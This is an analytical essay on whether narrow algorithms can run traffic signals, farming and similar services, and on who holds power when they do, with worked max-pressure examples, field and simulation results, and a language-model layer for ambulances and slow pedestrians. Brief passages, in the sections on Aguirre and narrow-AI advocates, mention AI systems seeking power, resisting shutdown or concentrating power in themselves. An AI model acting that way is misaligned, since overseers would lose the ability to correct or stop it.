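# Whether narrow algorithms can run traffic, farming, air quality and health monitoring, and who holds power when they do

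## The claim and its terms

Specialised software already handles many of the routine tasks that keep modern societies running. It sets the length of green lights, opens greenhouse vents, records factory chimney emissions and doses insulin, usually without anyone approving each step. Most of these programs are narrow systems, meaning software that can do only one bounded task, whether programmers wrote its rules by hand or trained a model on data. A general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a model that can do many unrelated tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each one.

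Some writers draw a large conclusion from the success of narrow systems. A society, they hold, can leave much of its regulation and maintenance to such programs, needs no general-purpose AI for the purpose, and gives up no power by doing so. That is really two propositions:

1. Narrow systems are sufficient for these functions.
2. Using them moves no power away from people.

Whether narrow algorithms can do these jobs and who holds power when they do are questions that need different evidence. Accident counts, crop yields and blood-sugar readings help answer the first. Even a perfect record on all of them would not settle the second, because a system can work flawlessly for its owner while the people who live under it lose their say. A system can also work badly without threatening anyone's power, as with a clumsy irrigation timer that the farmer can unplug.

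### How a control loop works

Much of the machinery in question is some form of control loop, a repeating cycle of measuring, comparing and acting. In a household thermostat, a sensor measures the air temperature, say 18 °C. A controller subtracts this reading from the target somebody has set, say 20 °C, to get an error of 2 degrees. An actuator, here the boiler switch, responds to the error by turning the heat on. The room warms, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this feedback because the result of each action becomes the input to the next.

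A simple thermostat uses two thresholds around its target, because a single threshold would make the boiler switch on and off every few seconds. It might turn the heat on below 19.5 °C, turn it off above 20.5 °C, and change nothing in between. Finer controllers scale their output to the error, which is the gap between the target and the measured temperature. In proportional control, the output is *u* = *K* × *e*, where *e* is the error and *K* is a constant that an engineer picks. If *K* is 20 per cent of full power per degree, an error of 2 degrees gives 40 per cent power and an error of half a degree gives 10 per cent. If *K* is too high, the temperature overshoots, because a hot radiator goes on heating the room after the valve closes. If *K* is too low, the room settles short of its target.

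The loop is attractive because it needs so little information. A thermostat has no model of the weather or the household. Sunshine, ten guests and a cold night all change the one temperature it measures, and the loop corrects for each of them even though no programmer listed them in advance. But relying on one number also makes the loop fragile. If someone leaves a window open in January, the boiler burns gas until a person notices. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the room goes cold while every reading looks normal. These are small examples of unforeseen events, which are situations that the designers or the training data didn't cover.

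A loop also cannot set its own purpose. Someone chooses twenty degrees on the thermostat, weighing comfort against the gas bill. An electricity company could add a second loop that lowers the target whenever the grid runs short, but a person at the company would still have chosen the second loop's goal.

Machines have long run unattended, and most of them are uncontroversial. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes cash machines, dishwashers, electronic toll collectors and automatic transmissions as closed systems that work without oversight, often better and more cheaply than people did. It cautions against extrapolating from these examples, because automating a task is a much smaller step than automating a job. When the article was published, a radiologist's full range of work still could not be automated.

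### Fresco: feedback for everything

*Designing the Future* (Fresco, 2007) describes farmland with electronic probes in the soil that track the water table, soil conditions and nutrients, and act on changes "without the need for human intervention". Jacque Fresco, the American designer behind the Venus Project, which campaigns for an economy without money, wants to extend this kind of feedback to whole cities and finally to the planet. He compares the result to the human nervous system, which informs the brain about an infected toe without a committee of cells having to meet. His more persuasive example is the elevator. Elevators carry millions of people a day without colliding because engineers designed them that way, and he asks why road transport could not work similarly.

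Fresco is reassuring about power. "Humans program machines and direct their use," he writes, and he sees the danger in the people who misuse them. Taken alone, these passages state the claim almost exactly, with the probes running the farm and people staying in charge.

The rest of the book doesn't fit that reading. Fresco welcomes "the gradual transfer of decision-making to machine intelligence" as the next phase of social evolution, and he thinks machines can easily replace humans in government. During a transition, engineers, programmers and analysts supervise the flow of goods. Later the system no longer needs most people. Computers design their own programs and repair their own circuits, linked centres coordinate transport, health care and education, and large machines act on people's behalf when unforeseen dangers arise. A system that can do all this is not narrow in any ordinary sense.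 So *Designing the Future* gives little support to the claim that narrow systems are enough, since Fresco expects far more general ones to take over the hard parts. Computers that design their own programs are also hard to reconcile with his assurance that humans do the programming.

Fresco does reserve one role for people, "selecting the desired ends". This role could matter a lot, because whoever sets the target of a loop largely controls it, but he says almost nothing about how people would do the selecting. He writes that once a society makes well-being and the environment its mission, the answers become readily available. This seems doubtful, because a cubic metre of water can go to an orchard or stay in the river, both uses serve the mission, and somebody has to rank them. The Venus Project's undated *What is the role of Cybernation as Decision Makers?* is more explicit about where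 this leads. It calls the arrangement a centralisation of decision-making and doubts that people will play any significant role in decisions by the later part of this century.

Fresco's partial reply is that he leaves personal life and lifestyle entirely to the individual, and that machines working for everyone would be fairer than corporations and politicians working for themselves. He may be right, but that is an argument that the transfer of power would be good, and the second proposition is that no transfer takes place.

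### Aguirre: tools instead of general agents

By contrast, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wants to keep machines from taking over decisions. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he breaks artificial general intelligence, or AGI, into three properties: autonomy (acting with little oversight), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them).

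Each property on its own is fairly harmless. Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future*, on the website Keep The Future Human, illustrates autonomy with an auction-bidding bot, generality with a small language model, and high competence in a narrow field with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and take hard work to manage. A system with all three, at or above the level of top human experts, can replace people wholesale, and nobody can reliably control it. Aguirre argues that most of what people want from AI requires only one or two of the properties. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Physicists would gain more from good instruments than from an artificial colleague. He concludes that governments should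 block systems that combine all three properties and let developers build the rest, which he calls "Tool AI".

Aguirre admits that some cures would come later. He thinks the delay is worth accepting because humanity can still build AGI after someone has shown how to do it safely, but it may not be able to undo a mistake.

Aguirre's argument supports the first proposition less than the word "tool" suggests. He defines Tool AI as a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI at roughly human level, and guaranteed control. He argues that society can do without AGI, which is a weaker claim than saying narrow systems are enough. An essay in the British magazine Prospect treats these as separate choices, one between AGI and AI as a tool, the other between all-purpose and domain-specific models. A traffic authority that used a language model to interpret accident reports would stay well within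 Aguirre's limits, but it would also be evidence that narrow systems are not enough.

Aguirre also argues in a footnote that driving looks like a narrow task, and fairly small AI systems can do it fairly reliably, but a system needs extensive knowledge of the world to reach the reliability that a safety-critical job demands. If he is right, nobody can tell from the name of a task whether a narrow system will be adequate, because that depends on how the system handles rare events.

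Aguirre writes that conventional software and narrow AI have a predictable scope even when their results are unpredictable. A chess program may play a move that no human foresaw, but it will only play chess. This makes such systems safer, but the protection is limited, since a program that only scores loan applications can still ruin an applicant. Aguirre therefore also wants people to stay closely involved and keep the key decisions. Where a system does act alone, he wants its makers to guarantee limits on its actions, state the probability of failure, and justify that figure. Mathematical proof is the strongest justification, though he concedes that it currently works only for quite short programs and simple properties.

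Aguirre warns that very powerful AI could concentrate power in a few companies, in governments, or in the AI systems themselves, and that most of humanity would lose in each case. He wants to block AGI first, and then to have public or non-profit development, payment for the people whose data trains the models, and AI assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users. He expects none of this to happen by default. Asked whether people can manage even tools, he answers with "a clear...maybe". In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, he ties races between AI developers to concentrated power and calls for liability, access limits and outside guardrails, according to the institute's summary. His views give little support to the second proposition, because he thinks people keep power over tools only where institutions ensure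 it.

Other advocates of narrow AI go further than he does and hold that the future could be excellent without general AI, even if nobody ever learns to make general AI safe. They argue that past inventions such as cars and airliners each served particular purposes, yet together transformed human life. Many specialised AIs, working with each other and with people, could do the same for medicine, transport and industry. These advocates grant that one well-behaved superintelligence would outperform the whole collection and might cost less to build. They prefer the collection because a program like AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, and so has no way to seek power or resist shutdown. Critics doubt that tools would stay tools once general agents were on sale. The advocates also concede that narrow AI could support surveillance states, and that systems could each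 optimise some local quantity until the whole breaks down. They add that controlling a narrow system means controlling its operators, which may well be easier than controlling a superintelligence but leaves those operators with power over everyone else.

### Running a service and governing people

The advocates' favourite examples are mostly services. When a controller adds six seconds to a green light or opens a valve in a field, it changes a physical quantity, sensors measure the result, and the next cycle can correct a mistake. Refusing someone a permit, by contrast, changes what that person may lawfully do. If the refusal is wrong, no sensor detects the error, and it stands until the person learns the reason and persuades an official or a court to reverse it. Good performance at timing lights is therefore weak evidence of how well software would decide whom to refuse a permit.

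The boundary is not always clear, as Fresco's treatment of law shows. Instead of passing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, he would rebuild transport so that accidents could not occur. This is an engineering change, but equipment can also govern people without anyone issuing them a decision. A vehicle that cannot exceed a certain speed constrains its passengers more than a law does, because a driver can break a speed limit in an emergency and argue about it afterwards.

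Four questions help show whether power has moved in a particular case. Who sets the target? Who can override the system, meaning who can in practice stop it, change it or appeal against what it does? Who sees the data? Who must obey? Even with a thermostat, the answers can change while the control loop stays the same.

| Question | Thermostat in an owner's house | Landlord's locked thermostat in a rented flat |
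|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target? | The owner | The landlord |
| Who can override? | The owner, at the dial | The landlord; the tenant can complain |
| Who sees the data? | The owner | The landlord, who can infer when the tenant is out |
| Who must obey? | Nobody else | The tenant, who lives with 18 °C |

The owner has delegated, meaning she has handed a chore to a device and can take it back this evening. The tenant has undergone a transfer of power, a lasting change in who sets targets, who can override, who sees the data or who must obey. Delegation can also become a transfer without any single decision to make it one, for instance when the owner's heating company stops supporting the manual dial. Writers on rule by algorithm and on "gradual disempowerment" chiefly fear this slow drift. A contractual right to override counts for little here if the person in the cold room can't turn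 up the heat.

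## Traffic signals that set their own timing

A traffic light constrains people more than a thermostat does, because everyone who reaches the junction has to obey it. Controlling signals is one of the oldest jobs that cities have given to machines, and most of those machines are still simple. How far a signal can set its own timing depends largely on what it measures.

Fixed-time signals do not measure traffic. Engineers count the cars on each approach, often by hand, work out how many seconds each direction needs, and store one plan for the morning peak, another for the evening and perhaps a third for Sundays. If a new supermarket nearby changes the traffic, the signals keep using the old plan until somebody counts the cars again.

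Vehicle-actuated signals have detectors, usually under the road surface, that register waiting and approaching cars. The controller extends a green while cars keep coming and ends it when a gap appears or the green reaches its maximum length. This is a control loop, but its rules are fixed and it has no information about the next junction. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, describe vehicle-actuated control as the prevailing practice, so it is the fair comparison for anything newer. They complain that many studies use fixed-time signals for the comparison instead.

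Adaptive signals change the timing plan itself, usually across many junctions. They can alter the cycle (the time in which every direction gets a turn), the split (each direction's share of the cycle) and the offset (the delay between a green at one junction and the green at the next). If two junctions are 400 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 kilometres an hour, an offset of about 29 seconds lets a group of cars reach both on green. SCOOT, a British system, and SCATS, from Sydney, gather detector readings from a whole network, work out new timings and send them back to the signals. In Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed and tried in Pittsburgh, each junction schedules its own greens around the vehicles it detects approaching, then sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way.

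*Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) reports that the adaptive systems SCOOT and SCATS improve travel times by up to 10 to 20 per cent where engineers calibrate them properly. Both systems need many sensors, central computers and regular human attention, which may explain why they are still uncommon in some countries. Aleksandar Stevanovic, a traffic engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, says in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* that only 4 to 5 per cent of American signals are adaptive. The most widely used systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per junction, according to federal data from 2014.

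### The max-pressure rule

Central control has technical drawbacks too. According to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026), it needs more computation as the network grows, a central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area, and traffic forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. Max-pressure control avoids these problems by having each junction act only on the queues around it. The idea comes from radio networks, where Tassiulas and Ephremides used it in 1992 to choose which link should transmit next. About twenty years later, Pravin Varaiya, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, and a team led by Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn separately adapted it to streets.

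At every update, the controller first computes a weight for each movement, meaning a path from one incoming road to one outgoing road:

*w* = *x* − Σ *r*ₚ × *x*ₚ

Here *x* is the number of vehicles waiting to make the movement. The sum runs over the movements *p* that these vehicles could make at the following junction. For each of them, *x*ₚ is the queue already there and *r*ₚ is the share of drivers who usually go that way. The controller then adds up the pressure of each phase, which is a set of movements that can have a green together:

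*P* = Σ *c* × *w*

The factor *c* is the saturation flow, the rate at which a queue empties on green. The phase with the highest pressure gets the green until the next update.

Suppose two one-way streets with the same saturation flow cross, so that *c* makes no difference. Going north-south, 12 cars are waiting and 3 are queued downstream. Going east-west, 8 cars are waiting and the road beyond is empty. The pressures are 12 − 3 = 9 and 8 − 0 = 8, so north-south gets the green. If 6 cars cross and no others arrive or leave, north-south has 6 cars waiting and 9 downstream, a pressure of −3, so the next green goes to east-west. A controller that didn't subtract the downstream queue would also switch here, since 8 is more than 6, but if 10 cars were still waiting north-south, it would keep sending cars towards a street that was filling up.

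The subtraction also helps the controller reduce congestion, measured here as the sum of the squares of all queues. Moving one car from the queue of 12 to the queue of 3 lowers the sum by 16, from 12² + 3² = 153 to 11² + 4² = 137. Moving one from the queue of 8 into the empty street lowers it by 14, from 8² = 64 to 7² + 1² = 50. Where each street feeds a single queue, the fall is always 2*w* − 2, where *w* is the difference between the two queues, so the movement with the higher pressure lowers the total more, and the controller can choose it without a forecast.

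Varaiya turned the idea into a guarantee for any feasible demand, meaning that some division of the green time gives every movement more capacity than its average arrivals. Suppose queues empty at 1,800 vehicles an hour on green. A street with 600 arrivals an hour needs more than a third of the time, and a cross street with 1,080 needs more than 60 per cent. The total is just over 93 per cent, which is feasible if we ignore the seconds lost at each change of lights. If the cross street has 1,260 arrivals an hour, the total rises to 103 per cent and no controller can stop the queues from growing.

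The theorem states that max-pressure keeps the long-run average queue bounded under any demand that some controller could handle, without needing to know that demand in advance. The proof, as Al Asif and colleagues present it, shows that the expected change in the sum of squared queue lengths over one step is at most *k* − ε|*X*|, where |*X*| is the size of the queues and *k* and ε are positive constants. When queues are long, this bound is negative, so the sum tends to fall. This limits the average queue to roughly *k*/ε. Since ε shrinks as demand approaches capacity, a network can be stable in this sense and still have very long queues.

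All of this holds for an idealised network:

- Vehicles that leave one queue join the next at once, with no driving time in between.
- Queues take up no space, so a street can always accept another car.
- Every turning movement has its own queue, whereas on many real streets a car waiting to turn blocks the car behind it.
- The share of drivers who turn each way is fixed, whatever the lights do.

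The assumption about space fails in heavy traffic, when control matters most, because a queue can stretch back through the previous junction and hold up cars that have a green light. Later versions of the rule deal with this, for instance by measuring each queue as a fraction of what its street can hold. Drivers' choice of route causes a different problem. Al Asif and colleagues cite an analysis by Smith and Mounce of a model network with two junctions and four routes, where drivers pick their own routes. Taking downstream queues into account raised delays at one junction without lowering them at the other. The network was small, so the result may not carry over to a city.

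The guarantee also applies only to averages. A lone car on a side street has a pressure of 1, so it could wait a very long time beside a busy main road unless engineers add a maximum wait.

### Counting vehicles or counting people

Suppose one of the eight east-west vehicles is a bus carrying 40 people, and every car holds one person. In *OCC-MP*, Ahmed, Liu and Gayah (2024) propose multiplying each weight by the average number of people per waiting vehicle. The eight east-west vehicles hold 47 people, an average of 5.875.

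| Direction | Waiting | Downstream | Pressure counting vehicles | Pressure counting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-south | 12 cars | 3 cars | 12 − 3 = 9 | 1 × 9 = 9 |
| East-west | 7 cars and a bus with 40 people | None | 8 − 0 = 8 | 5.875 × 8 = 47 |

The green now goes to east-west, so a different group of people waits, although the sensors, the formula and the traffic are otherwise the same. Three people on the bus would have been enough, because they would have given east-west a pressure of 10.

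Ahmed and colleagues still count the downstream queue in vehicles, because that part of the formula represents room on the road, and a full bus takes up no more of it than an empty one. Their rule also differs from ordinary bus priority, which can hold up a long line of cars for an empty bus. In their simulations of a street grid, buses gained, and cars lost less than under fixed priority rules. Many buses already have automatic passenger counters, so a city could supply the main input, though it would have to assume an average number of occupants for private cars.

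The right way to count a bus depends on the aim, which measurement cannot decide. Counting it as one vehicle among eight makes sense if the aim is to move vehicles, but ignoring its passengers is a serious error if the aim is to move people. A council might also want to give buses more priority than their passenger numbers alone would give them, to persuade people to leave their cars at home, or it might want to favour delivery vans. These are political choices about who should wait for whom, and a max-pressure controller encodes them in a weight that most residents will never see.

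Neither version counts pedestrians, so thirty people waiting at the kerb have a pressure of zero. Al Asif and colleagues describe several fixes, each with a number that somebody must choose. One design forces a green light for pedestrians after a crossing has been closed for a set time. In simulations, a shorter limit cut their waits substantially but delayed vehicles. Another adds waiting pedestrians to the pressure but multiplies their contribution by a factor between 0 and 1, because crossings handle people so quickly that pedestrians would otherwise outweigh cars. A design for roads with separate cycle lanes applies a conversion factor of 0.22 to bicycles, and leaves cyclists out of the calculation once the queue of motor vehicles takes up more than 85 per cent of the road section. There are engineering reasons for these numbers, but they also determine who has to wait when the road is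 full.

The same problem arises on the scale of a district. Once a district holds more than a certain number of vehicles, fewer get through as more arrive, and in the worst case traffic stops. Engineers can prevent this with perimeter control, which shortens the green lights on roads leading in. Drivers at the edge then wait so that traffic inside keeps moving. Existing max-pressure versions of perimeter control don't choose the protected area, so somebody has to draw its boundary beforehand and decide which neighbourhoods get the queues.

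### Trials on real streets

Field trials provide the best evidence, but there are few of max-pressure. Al Asif and colleagues report a trial at one junction in Jerusalem that cut travel times by about 4 per cent compared with the old fixed-time plan. A related controller at seven junctions in India and Indonesia cut delays on individual approaches by at most 12 to 30 per cent, though it did not account for downstream queues, which max-pressure needs for its guarantee. At a T-junction in Nesher, Israel, queues were shorter than under the existing actuated signal. Large and long trials remain scarce, and most of the literature relies on simulation.

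Google's Green Light has reached more junctions but automates much less. It is a free advisory service for city engineers. Google Research's *Green Light* explains that software uses the movements of cars in Google Maps data to infer a signal's current timing, including its cycle length, how it divides green time between directions, and its coordination with neighbouring signals. The software then looks for improvements, such as moving a few seconds of green from one direction to another. Engineers accept or reject each suggestion on a dashboard and make any changes with their own equipment, which can take as little as five minutes. Two weeks later, Google reports the effect.

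Google Research says "early numbers" indicate the potential for up to 30 per cent fewer stops and up to 10 per cent lower emissions. According to the page's footnotes, the data are averages from coordinated junctions, and the emissions come from a model that uses a single type of vehicle to represent all traffic. When the page appeared, the service covered just over 70 junctions in 14 cities. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* gives the same two figures for a programme in 18 cities, so it is safer to read them as an upper limit from the early phase than as a current average.

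Boston's figures are better evidence because the city did not rely on Google to produce them. According to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, engineers have retimed 114 junctions on the software's advice, and the city worked with INRIX, a traffic analytics company, to measure the results. In the second phase of the pilot, delay fell by 13.5 per cent on average and unnecessary stops by 20 per cent. At the best site, a junction in Charlestown, delay fell by 24 per cent. The changes can be tiny. Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* describes one near the North End that added seven seconds of green at one light and three at another.

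These numbers probably show a real improvement, but its size is less certain. Green Light selects the junctions with the largest predicted gains, and junctions with unusually bad traffic in one period tend to have better traffic in the next even if their timings stay the same. A comparison with similar junctions that kept their old timings would separate this effect from the effect of retiming, but the city's announcement doesn't include one. INRIX is also the city's partner in the project, and a fully independent evaluation would come from people with no stake in it.

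The improvement also depends on how the signals were timed before. Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer developing a similar tool with data from General Motors cars, told Scientific American that he puts little weight on his own best numbers. His early test in Birmingham, Michigan, cut time at junctions by up to 20 per cent and stops by up to 30 per cent, but the town had fixed-time lights and out-of-date car counts. Most of the 70 junctions behind Google's figures had no adaptive control either.

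Google also began with easy sites. Its product manager told the magazine that the tests avoided bus lanes, cycle lanes, trams and busy pedestrian crossings. The software is designed only to reduce stops for personal vehicles, which sometimes conflicted with what cities wanted. Seattle reversed one change because it brought no net benefit. Engineers in Manchester often ignored the suggestions because they had deliberately timed the lights to help buses or keep commuters out of residential streets. The narrow system did the analysis well enough in these cases, but it could not distinguish deliberate delays from unintended ones.

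### A hundred cities in a model

*Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a study in Nature Communications, reports that adaptive signals in China's 100 most congested cities reduced trip times by 11 per cent at peak hours and 8 per cent off-peak. These reductions come from simulations, as Electropages' *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (2025) explains, although the wording suggests a field experiment.

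The time savings, carbon savings and economic return are all estimates from models that used real measurements. These included traffic speeds that a Chinese navigation service published for one week in November 2022, and costs from records of 145 field projects. Electropages gives the carbon saving as more than 31 million tonnes a year, about 3 per cent of the 996 million tonnes it reports for Chinese transport in 2021. The study estimates annual costs of US$1.48 billion and benefits of US$31.82 billion, including time and fuel. Even a fifth of those benefits would be about four times the costs. The estimates are a good reason to try adaptive signals widely, but they don't show that any given city would get the study's 11 per cent. Electropages also mentions pilot cities in China where trip delays fell by up to 15 per cent, which is closer to a field result but describes the best case.

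### Controllers that learn in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The software picks a signal phase at a simulated junction, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring choices more likely. After thousands of runs, it has a policy that no engineer wrote. Researchers use simulators because training on real streets would expose drivers to thousands of bad decisions.

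In the 2026 study by Kwesiga and colleagues, the controller receives the number of vehicles in each lane and the time that the current green has lasted. It chooses among eight pairs of compatible phases. Ordinary code blocks any choice that would cut short a minimum green or skip a clearance interval, so the basic safety rules stay outside the learned part. The score is

*r* = −Σ *d*ᵥ / *d*ₘₐₓ

where *d*ᵥ is the delay of vehicle *v* and *d*ₘₐₓ is a maximum of 300 seconds. Against a well-tuned actuated signal, the trained controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement. Because the sum runs over vehicles, a full bus counts as much as a car with one driver, and someone waiting to cross on foot doesn't enter the score.

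The junction was hypothetical, with no right turns and the simulator's default driving behaviour. A controller trained on one pattern of trips did well on similar patterns but did worse on very different ones. When the researchers trained it on a varied set, it beat the actuated signal even on patterns unlike any in training.

Two other studies use more realistic settings. Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a real corridor with seven junctions and compared their controller with the signal plan in use there. Travel times fell by 2 per cent in the main direction and 24 per cent in the secondary one. Engineers had presumably already tuned the plan for the main direction, which would leave little to gain. Alsaqabi simulated a junction in Kuwait using real hourly traffic counts. The learned controller had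 46 per cent less delay than a fixed-time signal, the weaker comparison, and 34 per cent less than an actuated one.

Alsaqabi's gains held when demand changed by 15 per cent and when traffic switched from weekday to weekend patterns. These tests are useful, but they cover only variations on ordinary traffic. Some researchers have proposed adding language models to handle unforeseen events, such as a marathon or a burst water main. Learned controllers also lack a proven guarantee. Many of them use pressure as their score, but Al Asif and colleagues stress that the max-pressure guarantee does not automatically carry over, because the trained software does not have to pick the phase with the highest pressure. A more cautious design keeps the max-pressure rule and uses learning only to tune parts of it, such as the length of each green.

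The simulations are good reason to run field trials, but they are weak evidence of how much a city would gain. Real detectors fail, and drivers don't behave as the simulator's default settings assume. The controllers that do best in a published comparison also tend to be the ones its authors spent the most time on.

### Whether faster traffic attracts more driving

Green Light's stated purpose is to reduce emissions, and the 100-city estimate includes lower carbon emissions among the benefits. Any reduction depends on how much more people drive once driving is quicker. Some will drive instead of taking the bus, and others will accept a job further from home. Transport researchers call the extra traffic induced demand, as when a widened motorway fills up again. Stevanovic warned in Scientific American that the more a city favours cars over buses, bicycles and walking, the more people are likely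 to drive.

A small increase in driving would cancel the carbon savings. If, for illustration, junctions account for a quarter of the emissions on a typical city trip, Google's best case of a 10 per cent cut at junctions would reduce the trip's emissions by 2.5 per cent. About 2.6 per cent more driving would cancel that. The time savings leave room for much more driving than this. With trips taking 11 per cent less time, a commuter willing to spend an hour a day in the car could travel 12 per cent further in that hour.

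The trials described here were not designed to test whether drivers respond this way to better signals. Google's impact report arrives two weeks after a change, too soon to show whether people move house because of it. Boston measured delay and stops. Axios calls the city's 13.5 per cent figure a reduction in traffic, but the City of Boston reports it as a reduction in delay, which could fall even if the number of cars rose. A proper test would count vehicles for several years on the retimed roads, parallel streets and similar roads with unchanged lights.

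Some induced traffic seems likely, because shorter trips make driving more attractive whether they result from a new lane or a longer green light. The effect may be small at one junction, since saving a few seconds will hardly change where anyone lives, but it should grow as a city retimes whole corridors. The new trips have value for the people who make them, but they weaken the climate argument for retiming signals, which was already modest. A 2022 US Congressional Budget Office report, cited by Scientific American, attributes only about 2 per cent of the country's transport emissions to congestion. The local air quality argument is stronger, because fewer idling cars means less exhaust for the people who live and walk beside the junction, at least until more cars come.

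### Who holds power at the lights

On paper, Google's Green Light is a mild form of delegation, in which the city hands over the analysis but still decides the signal timing. Boston's engineers get a few recommendations each week and review them before changing anything, according to Axios. At a third of the junctions the city monitors, someone has to change the timing by hand. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) describes similar terms for Vancouver's pilot, which began on 17 July 2026 and runs to the end of 2027: the advice is not binding, Google has no connection to the signals, and the city can leave with 60 days' notice.

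The target is less clearly the city's own, because Google chose to minimise stops for personal vehicles. A city that wants something else has to notice the conflict itself and reject the suggestion. Manchester could do this because its engineers knew why each light was timed as it was. A town with one overworked engineer has the same right to refuse but is less likely to use it. Boston has kept its ability to retime signals itself for now. The city says its traffic centre carried out 81 conventional retimings in the fiscal year and usually makes more than 1,000 live adjustments a month.

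Staff who can override the lights also have power. In Los Angeles, prosecutors charged city traffic engineers with altering signals during a 2006 labour dispute. A better timing algorithm would not have changed the engineers' power, because this kind of power comes from access to the controls.

Power has shifted most clearly over data. A city that counts cars with its own detectors can check anyone's advice against its own records, but Green Light bases its recommendations on driving data that Google keeps. Google has a good privacy reason not to hand over individual journeys, but keeping the data also makes the company hard to replace. Daily Hive reports that Vancouver signed without competitive bidding because the service depends on Google's proprietary data and closed models. The city does not give Google its signal plans. Boston partly remedies its dependence on Google by also using INRIX,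 which gives the city a second opinion, though from another private company.

Google currently charges nothing, and its product manager declined to tell Scientific American whether it might charge later. If cities let their own traffic counts lapse in the meantime, they would find it hard to refuse a price, and the right to leave with 60 days' notice would be less useful than it looks. Power would gradually shift to Google. The Boston and Vancouver terms don't make this inevitable, and a city can guard against it fairly cheaply by continuing to count its own traffic.

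Everyone at the junction has to obey the new signal timing, including people the data leaves out. A longer green along a main road usually means a longer red for people crossing it. Boston's director of emerging technology told Axios that the retiming improves the experience for everyone, whether on foot, on a bicycle or in a car. He may be right, but the figures the City of Boston has published cover vehicle delay, vehicle stops and fuel, so they would not show whether pedestrians now wait longer at Atlantic Avenue.

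## Language models added to traffic signals for unexpected events

Most signal controllers reduce traffic to a set of queues. An ambulance stuck behind five cars adds one to the count, as a taxi would, and an elderly woman still halfway across when the lights change isn't counted.

A crash can cause the controller to give a green light to cars that cannot move. Suppose two one-way streets cross, and a crash blocks the road just beyond the north-south stop line. Twelve cars are waiting at the line, and the street ahead is empty because nobody can get past, so the max-pressure rule calculates a pressure of 12. East-west has 8 cars and a clear road, so its pressure is 8. The controller gives north-south the green at every update until the east-west queue grows longer than the north-south queue.

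Engineers can supply the missing information, just as passenger counters let a max-pressure rule give a bus priority based on how many people are on board. But they have to anticipate each kind of event and give it its own sensor and rule. A language model can take in a plain description of almost any event, so researchers have begun adding these models to traffic signals.

### A language model above an ordinary controller

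Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, place a language model above an ordinary controller, which still chooses the green lights. The model can change only the saturation flow *c* of each lane, the number by which the controller multiplies a queue to get its pressure.

In the crash example, setting *c* to zero for the blocked lanes cuts the north-south pressure from 12 to 0, so the green goes to the east-west street, where cars can move. Halving *c* isn't enough, because it only cuts the pressure to 6. East-west gets the green at first, but if the blocked queue reaches 17 cars while 8 are waiting east-west, the north-south pressure is 8.5 and the controller again gives the green to cars that can't move. For an ambulance, the model raises *c* in the ambulance's lanes, so *c* then represents how much priority a lane should get rather than how fast its queue empties.

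The same method works with model predictive control. In this approach, a controller simulates the queues a short time ahead, picks the signal timings with the lowest total penalty, carries out the first step and then recalculates.

At set intervals, the language model receives the layout of the junction, the time, place and type of the incident, some earlier cases, and step-by-step instructions. It identifies the lanes the incident affects and writes new values for them. The earlier cases come from a database that links each incident to its effect on traffic, and each effect to a suitable setting. For example, roadworks are linked to a closed lane, and a closed lane to a weight of zero. The software searches for similar incidents first and then for similar effects, because different incidents, such as a broken-down lorry and a burst pipe, may close the same lane.

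A second call to a language model checks whether the predicted effect makes sense, whether the settings suit it, and whether they apply to the right lanes. The system stores the verdict and the reasons with the case in its database, so it can improve after a mistake without retraining. However, this doesn't protect the first ambulance affected by a mistake, because the controller in the published algorithm adopts the new settings whatever the verdict. Wei and colleagues leave a safety filter to future work.

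### Results for ambulances and slow pedestrians

Wei and colleagues simulated one large junction during an hour of morning traffic. They sent ten ambulances through it, and in a separate test added elderly pedestrians who walked at 0.7 metres a second. At that speed, a pedestrian covers 21 metres during the minimum green of 30 seconds, compared with 39 metres at the normal 1.3 metres a second. The database began with three reports on crashes and three on roadworks, but none on ambulances or pedestrians.

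The table shows the average delay per ambulance and the share of elderly pedestrians who finished crossing on green. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for DeepSeek-V3 and the second is for GPT-4o. The "short prompt" contained only the junction layout and the incident.

| Test | No language model | Short prompt | Full system, first time | Full system, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, max-pressure, heavy traffic | 97.6 s | 65.1 / 71.5 s | 5.2 / 71.0 s | 0 / 6.3 s |
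| Ambulance, max-pressure, moderate traffic | 9.1 s | 12.5 / 11.1 s | 3.2 / 8.7 s | 1.7 / 4.1 s |
| Ambulance, predictive control, heavy traffic | 50.4 s | 65.7 / 47.1 s | 4.2 / 28.0 s | 1.9 / 5.4 s |
| Ambulance, predictive control, moderate traffic | 12.4 s | 7.8 / 12.8 s | 3.2 / 6.3 s | 1.3 / 3.8 s |
| Elderly crossing, max-pressure, heavy traffic | 30% | 4 / 16% | 84 / 98% | 99 / 99% |
| Elderly crossing, predictive control, heavy traffic | 19% | 23 / 28% | 40 / 86% | 83 / 97% |

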